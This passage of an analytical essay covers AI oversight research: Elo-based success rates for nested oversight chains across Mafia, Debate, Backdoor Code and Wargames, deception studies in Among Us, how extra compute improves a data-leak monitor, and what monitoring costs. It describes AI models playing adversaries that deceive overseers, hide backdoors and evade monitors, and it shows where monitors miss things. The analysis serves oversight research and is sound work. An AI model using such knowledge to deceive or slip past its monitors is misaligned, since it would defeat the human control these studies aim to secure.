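Suppose an intermediate model is added, 200 points above the trusted one. The trusted model's lead in overseeing it is 400 − 200 = 200 points, so the first check succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or 76%. The intermediate model then checks the newest one with the same lead and chance of success. The chain succeeds 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% of the time. With three steps, the figure falls to 56%.

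Chains help only if the game favours the overseer in this way. If equally capable models are evenly matched, a direct check across the 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time and a two-step chain 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single check is best in that case. When the game strongly favours the overseer, their formula puts the best number of steps at about one for every 174 points of the gap.

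Using the slopes they measured and the best number of steps, they estimate these success rates for a 400-point gap:

| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time in Debate, so the Debate figure is less reassuring than it looks. Wargames has the lowest rate even though general ability helps the overseer more than its opponent there, so a steep slope isn't enough if the overseer starts too far behind.

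All four rates are extrapolations that assume the fitted lines continue beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models in the study were 400 points apart.

The product formula also assumes the checks fail independently. If both checks in the example always succeeded or failed together, the chain would work 76% of the time instead of 58%. Shared blind spots, which weaken a panel of monitors, could therefore make a chain more reliable than the formula predicts. Engels and colleagues note, however, that dependence between steps could also compound errors.

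A developer might need a new chain for each generation of models. If each chain worked 99% of the time, the chance that none had failed would fall to one half after about 69 chains. If each worked 58% of the time, that chance would fall below one half after two chains. Chains are still mostly theoretical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using this kind of oversight in production.

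### Ability without spending

For a contest model, the most useful result is that the two roles have different slopes, so general progress in AI shifts the balance between them. If both sides gain D points of general ability, the overseer's odds of winning change by a factor of

10^((m1 − m2)D/400)

where m1 is the overseer's slope and m2 is the overseen system's. With slopes of 1 and 0.5, for illustration, a gain of 200 points on both sides multiplies the overseer's odds by about 1.8.

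The study varied the models' ability but not their spending. Neither side chose a budget, paid for its tokens or could save anything by giving up. In Backdoor Code, for example, the overseer always judged each program five times and took the majority verdict. The study's results therefore can't be used to calculate a dissipation rate.

Researchers can't get one from the ratings either. Suppose both sides make the same effort and the overseer wins 91% of the time. The overseer could be ten times as effective in a contest with r = 1, or a hundred times as effective in one with r = 0.5. With equal stakes, the two sides would together spend 16.5% of the prize in the first case and 8.3% in the second. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to vary how much computing one side uses while keeping its model the same.

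The games are also simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues told models to act as adversaries instead of training them to evade oversight, and a model that can describe an escape may not be able to carry it out. The hidden faults were often obvious to people. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, now several generations old.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated all four games on newer models. The closest test used Among Us, a game similar to Mafia in which crewmates try to identify and vote out hidden impostors. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) reports 8,718 games with 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. More capable models were generally better at identifying impostors but no better at deflecting suspicion from themselves, which agrees with the Mafia result.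 When each model played against copies of itself, its impostors were, on average, under more suspicion after a discussion than before it.

Mirakhor also found that an adversary's rating can measure something other than deception. Crewmates' ratings, which were based on wins, correlated at 0.81 with how well they identified impostors. Impostors' ratings correlated at only 0.22 with how well they reduced suspicion, and were more closely related to how well they combined killing with survival.

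This may help to explain a conflicting result in *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which rated 18 models over 2,054 games. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better impostors than other models but no better as crewmates. The "deception" rating was based on wins, so it may partly reflect efficient play. An overseer would still lose to an adversary that won through efficient play rather than deception.

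The rules of the game can matter more than the choice of model. In Mirakhor's games between copies of one model, adding a second impostor against four crewmates cut the crewmates' win rate from 94% to 46%. In 26 of 37 pairings of different models, the crewmates came out ahead both before and after the models swapped roles.

A smaller version of Mafia shows how the judge affects a contest. A detective who knows the culprit's identity and the culprit both try to persuade a villager, whose vote decides the game. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, fitted this formula to 14,000 games:

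log-odds that the culprit wins = v(m − d)

Here m is the culprit's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference between the two. The formula describes a difference-form contest between the culprit and the detective, with v in place of the constant k, so how much a lead in skill matters depends on the villager, who acts as judge.

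Larger models had no consistent advantage in Costa and Vicente's games. As villagers, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 50.6%, about the same as guessing. A developer who chose a monitor by its general ability could therefore choose a poor one.

### What more computing buys a monitor

Few studies have varied how much computing a monitor uses while keeping its task the same. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, did so for the narrow problem of detecting whether an assistant has given one customer another customer's data. The monitor runs the request again with the other customer's data changed. If the requested detail in the answer also changes, the monitor reports a leak. Its accuracy was 88.4% with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight.

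Most of this improvement follows from arithmetic. The data came from lists of four possible values, so the monitor misses a leak only if every run produces the same value. The chance of that is 1 in 4 with two runs, 1 in 64 with four and about 1 in 16,000 with eight. Averaging performance on leaks and on clean answers gives theoretical accuracies of 87.5%, 99.2% and almost 100%.

The ratio form doesn't fit this pattern because r rises with the number of runs. The theoretical odds of catching a leak are 3 to 1 with two runs and 63 to 1 with four, which implies an r of about 4.4, and doubling the runs again implies an r of about 8. The difference form fits better, because each extra run multiplies the odds by roughly four. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) notes that independent attempts at a task gain exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing, which corresponds to r = 1. The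 study concerns agents' performance on tasks, but researchers could compare monitors against the same benchmark.

Xu's experiment included no attempt to avoid detection, and extra runs helped catch leaks only in the parts of the answer that the monitor compared. When the monitor compared only the detail the customer had asked for, it caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. Comparing whole answers caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean answers.

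Models that had to imagine the answer from a second run were right 50.4% of the time, compared with 90.0% for models that saw a real one. When leaks were plainly visible, telling monitors what to check raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. Xu found no sign that more capable models were better monitors, but a sample of nine models could reveal only a large effect. Improving the instructions may therefore be a cheaper way to raise a1 than using a larger model.

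### What monitoring costs

No developer appears to have published the cost of its monitoring relative to the cost of the systems it monitors. The share of an agent's work that a developer monitors isn't enough to calculate this ratio, because the cost also depends on the monitor's price, how many times it reads each record and how much staff time the alerts take.

Research on monitors offers only indirect evidence. Because monitoring is expensive at scale, *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) mainly tested models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens. Their miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and some monitors with lower miss rates raised more false alarms. The cost of monitoring a task depends on how many tokens the monitor reads and writes, as well as the price per token.

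Comparing four or eight runs with Xu's method takes about four or eight times as much computing as producing a single answer. If one request in a hundred contains a leak, going from four runs to eight would prevent roughly one missed leak in every 6,400 requests. Assuming false alarms didn't change, the four extra runs per request would be worthwhile only if preventing a missed leak were worth more than about 26,000 runs.

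A monitor that is cheap relative to the agent can still be expensive per violation caught. If an agent's work on a task costs $1 and a monitor reads the record for 10 cents, monitoring adds 10% to the cost. But if one task in a thousand contains a violation and the monitor catches half of them, the developer pays $200 per catch, not counting any staff time spent on false alarms.
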